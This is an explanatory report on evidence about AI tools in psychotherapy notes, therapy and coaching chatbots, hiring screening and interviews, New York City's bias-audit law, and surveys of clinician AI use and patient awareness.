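At intake, software can help decide how urgently a new patient needs care and who should provide it. A therapist may notice at the first appointment that a patient needs more help than the screening suggested, but she can't correct the result for patients the software sent elsewhere or those who stopped seeking care.

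Ilana Marcucci-Morris, an intake social worker at the US health system Kaiser Permanente, told News From The States that she often has to calm patients who were "sent down the wrong path". Software may not be the only cause, since Kaiser therapists interviewed for Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* complained that phone operators without mental health training now route patients, a job licensed therapists used to do.

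A therapist can check AI-drafted notes against her memory of the session. She can also judge an AI's treatment suggestions, preferably after forming her own view, because seeing them first could bias her. *When the chart is watching back*, an AAMFT article for family therapists, warns that the models behind these tools learned mostly from medical and diagnostic approaches that focus on the individual. If a family therapist thinks a teenager's anxiety comes from conflict between the parents, the AI may still describe it as the teenager's disorder. None of the therapy trials described here tested how often therapists catch a bad suggestion.

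Chatbots can also help clients with exercises between sessions. The psychiatrist John Torous expects a "hybrid or blended model of care", in which therapists treat patients while AI assistants help with homework and give the therapist feedback (NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026)). If 25 clients each chatted for 20 minutes four times a week, they would produce about 33 hours of conversation each week. The therapist would probably read a summary instead of the full conversations, and the summary could leave out the same things as an AI note.

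When a chatbot treats someone on its own, nobody can approve each reply before the client sees it, because replies have to arrive within seconds. A supervisor can read conversations afterwards or respond when software flags a danger, but the client may already have read a harmful reply by then.

### AI notes in psychotherapy

Suppose a therapist asks a client how things are at home. The client looks away, says nothing for ten seconds and then quietly answers, "Fine." An AI note drafted from the transcript might read "Client reports no problems at home", though the therapist may have concluded the opposite. She can correct the draft if she reads it soon afterwards, but after six more sessions that day she may have forgotten the silence. A colleague who later reads the uncorrected note would not know about the silence either.

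KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (2026), an opinion article, makes this complaint about AI summaries in general. It also mentions therapists who found suicidal thoughts, substance abuse or past trauma in notes that the patient had never brought up. AAMFT's article warns that summaries "flatten nuance", but accepts that the tools free up therapists' attention. These accounts describe what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

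Therapists at Kaiser have given some of the most detailed testimony about using these tools. In 2024, Kaiser announced that it was rolling out Abridge, an ambient scribe. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser's press release did not make clear that the tool records entire appointments, including therapy sessions. In March 2026, mental health workers and nurses in Northern California held a one-day strike over Kaiser's use of AI.

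The therapists who spoke to Proof News worried mainly about privacy and workload, and said little about lost emotional nuance. One asked whether saving five minutes was worth a possible data breach. Two feared Kaiser would use the time saved to justify larger caseloads, which would also leave less time to check the notes. But Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a pain clinic, called the drafts "pretty darn good" and liked having a transcript to consult at the end of a busy day. Kaiser's spokesperson said the tool is optional for clinicians and patients. A few interviews during a contract dispute can't show what most Kaiser therapists think, or how accurate the notes are.

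Whelan wants Kaiser to destroy each audio recording once she has finished her note. This would let her check a doubtful phrase first, and it would reduce the harm from a later breach. But a client who disputed the note months later would have no recording to point to. Kaiser says it deletes the material after a limited period, but did not disclose how long.

Handwritten notes also leave out most of what happens in a session. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded an advocacy group for psychotherapy, points out that a therapist might traditionally write only a few sentences about a patient's progress. An AI tool can therefore miss the emotional meaning of a session and still record more private detail than the client expected.

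### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy by text. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

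Therabot users had unlimited access and regular prompts for four weeks, then four more weeks when they could still start conversations themselves. After eight weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

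These percentages measure the change among Therabot users, some of whom would probably have improved without it, so the chatbot's own effect is likely smaller. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. The waiting list is a more useful comparison for people who would otherwise get no help. Almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment.

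The participants also had more protection than most chatbot users. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The researchers checked conversations and were ready to step in if a user was in danger or the chatbot responded badly, though they rarely saw either problem. Jacobson says this level of oversight sets his team apart in a field where many developers are rushing out products that haven't been shown to be safe. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with human oversight, and people who use the same software without that oversight might not be as safe.

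More than 90% of replies from earlier versions of Therabot followed good therapeutic practice. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies could still contain one or two that did not, though most of those would probably be harmless.

Close monitoring is much harder with many users. The 106 participants produced roughly 640 hours of conversation in eight weeks, or 80 hours a week. At the same rate, 100,000 users would produce 75,000 hours a week, enough to occupy about 1,900 full-time staff if they read at the pace of the chat. Staff could read faster than that, but a company would still have to rely heavily on software to choose which conversations they see. If the software missed a suicidal user, the staff would probably miss that user too.

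Limiting a chatbot's hours would make it easier to supervise. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults, researchers opened the chatbot only for scheduled sessions, to keep the timing consistent. But some of Therabot's users wrote to it in the middle of the night, when they felt unwell and few therapists would be available. Michael Heinz, first author of the Therabot study, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the researchers still warn that such chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight.

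### AI used alongside a therapist

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool that patients in Britain's National Health Service used alongside group therapy. Patients who used it were more engaged and had better clinical outcomes. But the researchers did not assign the tool at random, so its users may have been more motivated to begin with. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that developed it.

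A randomised trial published in 2026, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared an AI support tool with digital workbooks. Cognitive behavioural therapy relies heavily on exercises that patients do on their own, and people with the AI tool engaged more with these exercises. After six weeks, however, their symptoms had not improved more than those of people with the workbooks, so a clinic shouldn't assume that patients who spend more time on a tool are getting better.

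Participants in that trial used the tool without a therapist, so the trial can't show what the tool adds to therapy. A trial to answer that question would take patients who already see a therapist and randomly give half of them the AI tool. Neither study did this, so the benefit of combining the tool with therapy remains uncertain.

The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* found that 18 studies included some human support, such as a clinician or a supervising teacher, while eight tested chatbots without it. An average across all of them would therefore be a poor guide to the effects of an unsupervised chatbot. The studies lasted less than four weeks on average and three months at most, so they can't show the effects on people who use chatbots for emotional support for much longer.

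### Trials of coaching chatbots

Coaching helps people set and reach personal or professional goals. It does not treat illness, and anyone can call themselves a coach. Researchers have tested coaching chatbots mainly on whether users reach their goals.

Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022), compared two trials with students at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, some students had six monthly sessions with a professional coach. In the second, which began in 2019, some students used Vici, a chatbot that followed a script to help them set goals and check their progress. Each trial had a control group without coaching. Students rated how far they had achieved two goals and how difficult the goals were, and the researchers multiplied these ratings to get a score.

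| Group | Start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| No coach, same trial | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Chatbot | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| No coach, same trial | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

After six months, students coached by a chatbot and students coached by humans both scored significantly higher than the groups without coaching, and their scores did not differ significantly from each other. Students without a coach improved too, perhaps partly because the surveys kept reminding them of their goals.

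This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears that a chatbot works as well as a coach. The researchers did not randomly assign students to one or the other, and the trials took place in different years. Students could also keep using the chatbot, Vici, during the last three months, after human coaching had ended. Only 75 of the 134 students assigned to the chatbot completed every survey, compared with 94 of the 105 assigned to a coach. The chatbot trial's control group lost just as many people, so Vici may not be the reason students dropped out, but the scores exclude everyone who stopped answering.

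In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 leaders, nearly all from one multinational education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot combined a script with generative AI. The coached groups were supposed to have an hour of coaching a week for four weeks.

Afterwards, leaders with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65%, compared with 55% for those with the chatbot and 50% for those on the waiting list. Only the leaders with a human coach did significantly better than those on the waiting list, and they also reported less stress. Twelve of the 37 leaders given the chatbot never really used it, while only one of the 38 with a human coach did not take up the sessions. Chatbot sessions lasted 18 minutes on average instead of an hour.

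The chatbot may still have helped the leaders who used it. These 25 leaders averaged 60% success on the first goal, compared with 49% for people on the waiting list who later took up their coaching. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect larger effects. However, the leaders who used the chatbot may have been unusually motivated.

A month may have been too short to show a gain. In the student trials, neither the chatbot nor the human coaches had produced any gain after one month, although the students with human coaches saw them only monthly. Some leaders may also have been disappointed to get a chatbot when colleagues got a person, and four of them asked for a human coach. But a company that buys a chatbot for busy managers should expect many of them to ignore it. Neither set of trials measured how often the chatbot gave bad advice.

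### Standards for AI coaches

The International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) sets basic and advanced requirements for AI coaching systems. At the basic level, the system must tell clients before coaching begins that it is not human and get their agreement to be coached without a human. It must also warn that it is not meant for mental health, explain where to get help and give basic instructions for finding a human coach. At the advanced level, it must check what clients write for signs of mental health risk.

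The standards do little to ensure that anyone checks the coaching. At least one coaching expert must review the system's design, but can approve a good design without seeing what the chatbot later tells a distressed employee. Providers can certify their own systems and choose which elements they claim to meet. Four of the seven members of the working group that wrote the standards had ties to AI ventures, including Terblanche, who was affiliated with the website for Vici. Their experience was useful, but they had an interest in setting requirements that such products could meet.

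### Who can see a workplace coaching conversation

In workplace coaching, the employer usually pays, while the employee talks about problems that may involve the employer. Human coaches face this conflict too. The International Coaching Federation's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025) advises them to agree in advance with the client and the paying organisation on what information they will share. It also warns that others may be able to see information on company devices, and that coaches have no legal privilege, so a court can order them to disclose what a client said.

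An AI coach usually creates a fuller record than a human coach does. Some human coaches keep only the contract and contact details, so there may be little for an employer or court to obtain. A chatbot that remembers previous conversations has to store something about them, often in the employee's own words.

Valence sells employers an AI coach called Nadia. According to Valence's *Privacy Policy* (2025), employers can't read employees' chats through the app. But employers may request the chats, or Valence may share them, in cases such as a risk of harm, illegal activity, a court order or an internal investigation. Employers also decide how long to keep the data, and employees who want their chats deleted have to ask their employer.

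Suppose an employee asks the AI coach how to deal with a manager who keeps criticising her. She mentions that she has been sleeping badly and has missed a deadline. Two months later, she files a complaint against the manager, and the company opens an investigation. Under this policy, the company could obtain the chat and use the missed deadline to defend the manager. She might have spoken less freely if the app had told her this before she began, rather than only in a privacy policy.

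Employers may also have good reasons to request a chat, for instance when someone has threatened a colleague. None of these sources shows how often employers do so or how many employees know that employers can.

Coaching chats can also affect people who never use the tool. Valence's *1 million AI coaching conversations* reports that the most common topic is performance management, including preparing for reviews and giving feedback to staff. A manager who asks the AI how to review an employee may give it details about that employee and then follow its advice. The employee has not agreed to this and may never learn that AI helped shape the review.

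Privacy can also conflict with safety. Valence monitors chats for signs of self-harm, or acts on those signs, only if the employer instructs it to. Monitoring could help an employee in danger, but it could reveal a mental health problem to the employer. Alerts could go to an outside crisis service instead, so that the employee's manager would not have to know.

### The case from access and cost

According to Jacobson, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental health provider. A therapist who saw 25 of them a week would reach fewer than 2% at any one time. Training more therapists would help but takes years, while a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once.

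Coaching is scarce in much of the world too. Terblanche and colleagues put the average price of an organisational coach in Africa at about $100 a session. Fewer than 2,000 of the more than 40,000 coaches registered with the International Coaching Federation were in Africa. Even in rich countries, companies mostly reserve coaches for managers and senior leaders. A chatbot could be worth offering to everyone else even if it is less effective than a human coach.

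This argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no therapy or coaching. The Therabot trial supports it for therapy, provided that someone can step in during a crisis, and the student trials give it some support for coaching. A cheap service can still do harm if it gives dangerous advice or delays someone from seeking better care.

The argument is weaker when an organisation uses AI to replace care that people already have. The mental health workers' union at Kaiser asked for a contract stating that AI would assist therapists and not replace them, and Kaiser refused, according to KQED. Kaiser may only want flexibility, so the refusal doesn't prove that it plans to replace anyone. But if a chatbot replaced a patient's therapist, the patient would need evidence that it works as well as the therapist, and a trial that compares the chatbot with a waiting list can't provide that.

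## Experiments and audits in hiring and career tools

An employee can read a coaching chatbot's advice and ignore it, but a job applicant usually can't see how an employer's software scored the application, so the employer has to catch any mistakes.

### The hiring sequence and the top 20 of 400

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) divides recruitment into four stages: finding candidates, screening them, interviewing them, and choosing whom to hire. AI can be used in all of them. Besides ranking résumés, it can draft messages to potential candidates, write interview questions and summarise interview transcripts, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes. After hiring, employers can use similar software to score employees' work, and the scores can influence who is promoted or dismissed. The experiments described here all concern hiring, so they provide little evidence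 about appraisal or dismissal.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software scores each application, and a manager reads the 20 with the highest scores, interviews five people and hires one. The manager makes the final choices, but only after the ranking has eliminated 380 applicants (95%). If the 20th application scored 84.1 and the 21st scored 84.0, a 0.1-point difference determined which of them the manager read.

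A manager who reads only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest can reject an unsuitable applicant among them, but she won't see a suitable one ranked 150th because of a gap in his employment. Suppose there are 400 applicants, and she would judge 30 of them strong if she read every application. If the software puts 12 of those 30 in the top 20, she will miss the other 18, however carefully she reads.

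At one minute each, reading all 400 applications would take almost seven hours, while reading 20 would take 20 minutes. A manager without software might read only the first 20 to arrive, which would contain an average of 1.5 strong candidates if applications arrived in random order. The ranking in this example does much better than that. Whether it would also do better than a person who skims all 400 depends on the software and on how carefully the person reads.

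### Choosing candidates beside a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who read hiring software's recommendations correct any bias in them. They recruited 528 people online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. All five candidates were men. Two were white, two were from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was clearly unqualified. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates for quality and signalled race through names and membership of organisations such as a Black student union.

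Each participant first chose without AI and then completed three more rounds with simulated AI recommendations. In one round, the AI treated the two racial groups equally. In another, it was moderately biased, at a level the researchers had measured in three real language models. In the third, it was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias in favour of white candidates, and others saw bias in favour of the other group.

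Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often they picked two white candidates for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
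| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly more, but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones.

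The four qualified candidates in this experiment were about equally good, so a participant could reasonably use the AI's recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set, and a single recommendation of two white candidates doesn't look suspicious. A manager would have to compare many recommendations to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bias can pass through a human reviewer unnoticed, but weaker evidence that reviewers would follow the AI when it recommended someone plainly unsuitable.

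The researchers also tested whether an implicit association test would help. It measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates were about 13% more likely to choose against racial stereotypes, for example by favouring Black candidates for high-status jobs. This result is uncertain because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. They also found no significant change in how closely people followed the AI.

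People who thought the AI's recommendations were good or important made more biased choices, but even those who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though an online experiment with invented candidates supports few conclusions about professional recruiters.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address this problem. But human involvement does seem to make the results fairer in some systems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) studied a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters' own searches produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations before searching for more candidates themselves.

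Bogers studied gender and Wilson and colleagues studied race, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The recruiters on the platform could also look beyond the candidates in front of them, while the participants in the experiment could not. A manager who reads only the top 20 candidates has the same limit, unless she goes back to the other 380.

### AI interviews with human decisions

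AI can also collect information for a human to judge, without recommending anyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications in three months and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

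The AI told applicants at the start that it was not human and that a recruiter would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores before deciding whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
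|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, and about eight more people were still employed after a month. The share of people with offers who were still employed after a month was also slightly higher with AI interviews (56% compared with 53%), whereas we might expect it to be lower if recruiters had simply become less selective. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

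In a survey, 61% of recruiters at the firm predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse than their own. They were wrong, perhaps partly because the AI's interviews gave them more information to judge. Transcripts show that the AI covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers.

Recruiters gave AI interviews higher scores, but some of that difference may also come from who judged the interviews. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, while a recruiter who had not taken part judged each AI interview. Having some recruiters judge their colleagues' interviews would have tested this.

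When the firm let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, because the AI could interview them immediately. People who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a human. A follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* found that offering a choice can disadvantage less experienced applicants, because an employer can treat which interviewer an applicant chooses as a sign of ability.

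About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. Among applicants who answered a survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the hiring results.

Human review took longer after an AI interview. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The extra wait exceeded the time the firm saved by interviewing people sooner. Recruiters may have reviewed AI interviews more carefully, or the interviews may have waited in a queue. When the AI had conducted the interview, recruiters also gave it less weight and the language test more.

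The jobs were entry-level, and the interviews were short and structured. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

AI interviews can also help employers choose whom to interview further. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those chosen from résumés. AI ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés gave employers the least information.

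### Career tools and résumés that AI writes

Applicants use AI to write résumés and cover letters, practise for interviews and get career advice. The closest evidence on career advice comes from the coaching trials, which measured how far people felt they had reached their goals, not whether they found better jobs. The evidence on writing is stronger. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help improved the writing in applicants' résumés and increased hiring.

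An applicant who uses a chatbot to write a résumé has to check the draft for errors. If the chatbot changes "helped prepare the budget" to "managed the budget", the résumé will contain a false claim unless the applicant corrects it. The applicant knows the facts best, but also has a reason to leave in a flattering mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reviews experiments by Takano in which instructions to the AI and human checks each reduced unsupported claims in résumés, but neither removed every subtle error.

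Xu and colleagues studied the use of AI to both write and judge résumés. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common and had several models rewrite the opening summaries. They then showed a model two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and asked it which was stronger.

The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between two probabilities:

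self-preference = probability of choosing the model's own summary − probability of choosing the human's summary

After adjustment for writing quality, the major models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human's. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so a difference of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%.

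The models were less consistent in preferring their own writing to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own. An applicant may therefore gain more from using any good model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Suppose half of the 400 applicants in the earlier example used the employer's model and half wrote their own. Without any preference, each group would get about ten of the top 20 places. With the advantage from the simulations, the AI users would get 11 or 12 and the others eight or nine, so one or two people who wrote their own résumés would miss the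 shortlist because of the preference.

The effect could be smaller in real hiring. The models compared only the summaries, without a job description, while a real system would usually score the whole résumé against a particular job. Employers can also reduce the bias by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. These methods reduced the preference for AI writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

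AI can now write or judge the text at almost every step before a manager sees an application. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an employer that drafts a job listing with AI, applicants who submit chatbot-written résumés, and another AI system that recommends some of the applicants to a manager. An applicant can paste the listing into a chatbot and ask for a matching résumé, and the screening software may favor that résumé because it matches.

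If AI-written résumés do better, more applicants will use AI, which will put those who write in their own words at a greater disadvantage and push more of them to use it too. If nearly everyone uses it, the advantage will mostly disappear, but résumés will become more alike and employers will learn less about applicants from them. Employers may then find AI interviews more attractive because they provide information that a polished résumé doesn't. No study described here followed a real labour market through this process, so its speed and effects are uncertain.

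### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must get an independent audit of such a tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use it. The law doesn't require employers to offer applicants an alternative.

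Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation at the centre of these audits:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report ratios by sex and race but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

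The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software.

Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. In the earlier example, the employer might argue that its manager relies mainly on résumés and interviews, with the ranking as a minor factor. That could be true of the 20 people she considers, but the ranking was the only factor for the other 380. Colorado, California and Connecticut have written their own definitions of automated decisions, which raise similar questions.

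For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers about four months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, since they might not use such software or might have concluded that the law did not cover them. Of 26 employers who answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell how many employers are failing to comply.

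The published results looked favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor audit, because publishing it could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs more than the fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

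In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The Comptroller did not establish that each of the 17 broke the law.

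The department had relied heavily on complaints, but applicants often don't know when AI has screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants whose employers give no notice therefore have the best reason to complain but are unlikely to do so. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

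Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 published audits and found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. If, in the example above, another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and none of them had advanced, the reported ratio would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.67.

Audits of software that scores applicants can also miss differences in parts of the ranking. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, as *Local Law 144* (2023) explains in a critique of the law's statistics. Suppose the 400 applicants are 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the top 20 contains 16 men and four women, the manager will read 8% of the men's applications and 2% of the women's, a ratio of 0.25.

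### What selection rates leave out about the manager

The city's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole decision process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit of the software alone can't show what the manager does with its output. If the software's top 20 candidates are ten men and ten women, it looks fair even if the manager interviews only the men. The audit result will look bad if the software favours men, even if the manager corrects the imbalance by searching further down the list.

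Auditing the final selections would reveal both outcomes, but not how carefully she reviewed the applications. Equal selection rates for men and women could mean that a manager corrected a biased ranking, or that she approved a fair one without reading any applications. Equal rates also don't show that the right people advanced, because software that misses the best men and the best women equally often would have an impact ratio of 1.0.

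*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarizes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. An employer could get some of that benefit from a nominal review, since applicants can't judge the review's quality and don't see how long the manager spent on it.

To measure the manager's contribution, an employer could record which applications she opens and how often she departs from the ranking. It could also ask someone who can't see the scores to read a random sample of the applications she never opened. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 380 unread applications would contain about five of the 18 strong candidates she missed.

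## Surveys of use, awareness and disclosure

Trials and pilots show how AI tools perform in particular hospitals and companies. Surveys give rougher estimates of how many professionals use these tools and how many of the people affected know about this use.

### How 81% of physicians came to be AI users

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), states that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally. The full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), gives the figure as 81% but labels it "awareness or use". The survey listed 17 uses of AI and asked physicians which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. Another 9%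 were unsure which uses their practice offered, and the AMA counted them in the 81%.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one listed way | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Comparing 81% with 38% in 2023 slightly exaggerates the growth, because the 2023 figure excludes people who were unsure. On the stricter measure, use nearly doubled, from 38% to 72%. The AMA has also lengthened its list of uses since 2024, and warns that changes to the questionnaire limit comparisons between years.

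Most physicians use AI for something, but only a minority use it for any single task. That majority includes both physicians who only ask AI to summarise research and those who start every note from an AI draft. Summarising research was the most common use, at 39%. About 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share who used it to draft replies to portal messages roughly doubled in two years, from 9% to 19%.

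A survey by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America found even wider use. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 89% of the 1,007 clinicians surveyed had used AI for work in the past year. That figure includes anyone who tried it even once, whereas the AMA asked about current practice. Among primary care doctors, 78% had used AI to look up medications, 53% to review patients' test results or images and 50% to write clinical notes.

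Only 20% of the clinicians in the Gallup survey had formal training in AI. The AMA found that 73% of physicians had some training, but it counted training from any source, including AI companies. Of those with training, 11% said they had received a lot.

Hospitals may not know about all of this use. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* cites a survey in which 40% of healthcare professionals had come across unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used them. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software, so it has an interest in making unapproved tools look like a problem. But if the figures are roughly right, a hospital with a strict disclosure policy would still fail to tell some patients about AI use.

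These surveys provide little evidence about therapy and none about hiring. The AMA's sample included psychiatrists, but its overall figures combine them with other physicians. Neither the ICO's conversations with employers nor the Cornell students' search for audits produced an estimate of how many employers use AI in hiring or how many applicants know about it. Applicants may well know less than patients do, since a rejected applicant often has no message or note to examine.

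### How few patients know

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 16% said that a doctor or other healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. People with a postgraduate degree were more likely to say yes (25%) than people with a high school education or less (11%), but nearly half of each group was unsure. Among those who said yes, 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

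AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, found that the share of adults aged 50 and over who believed their providers used AI more than doubled, from 8% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. AARP nevertheless concludes that awareness has "barely moved". Only 9% said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care.

Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, points out that the AMA and Pew surveys measured different things, so the 65-point gap between the AMA's 81% and Pew's 16% is not the share of patients whose doctors didn't tell them about using AI. A physician can use AI to summarise research without using it on any particular patient's information, and patients may not think of that as AI in their own care.

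Portal messages show how different the two shares can be. Suppose every patient sends five messages a year to one physician, 19% of physicians have a drafting tool, and those physicians start from the draft for one reply in five, the rate in Stanford's 2023 pilot. About two-thirds of those physicians' patients, or 13% of all patients, would receive at least one AI-drafted reply a year. AI notes, chart summaries and test-result comments would add many more patients. The true share of patients whose care has involved AI is therefore probably well above 16%, but none of these surveys measured it.

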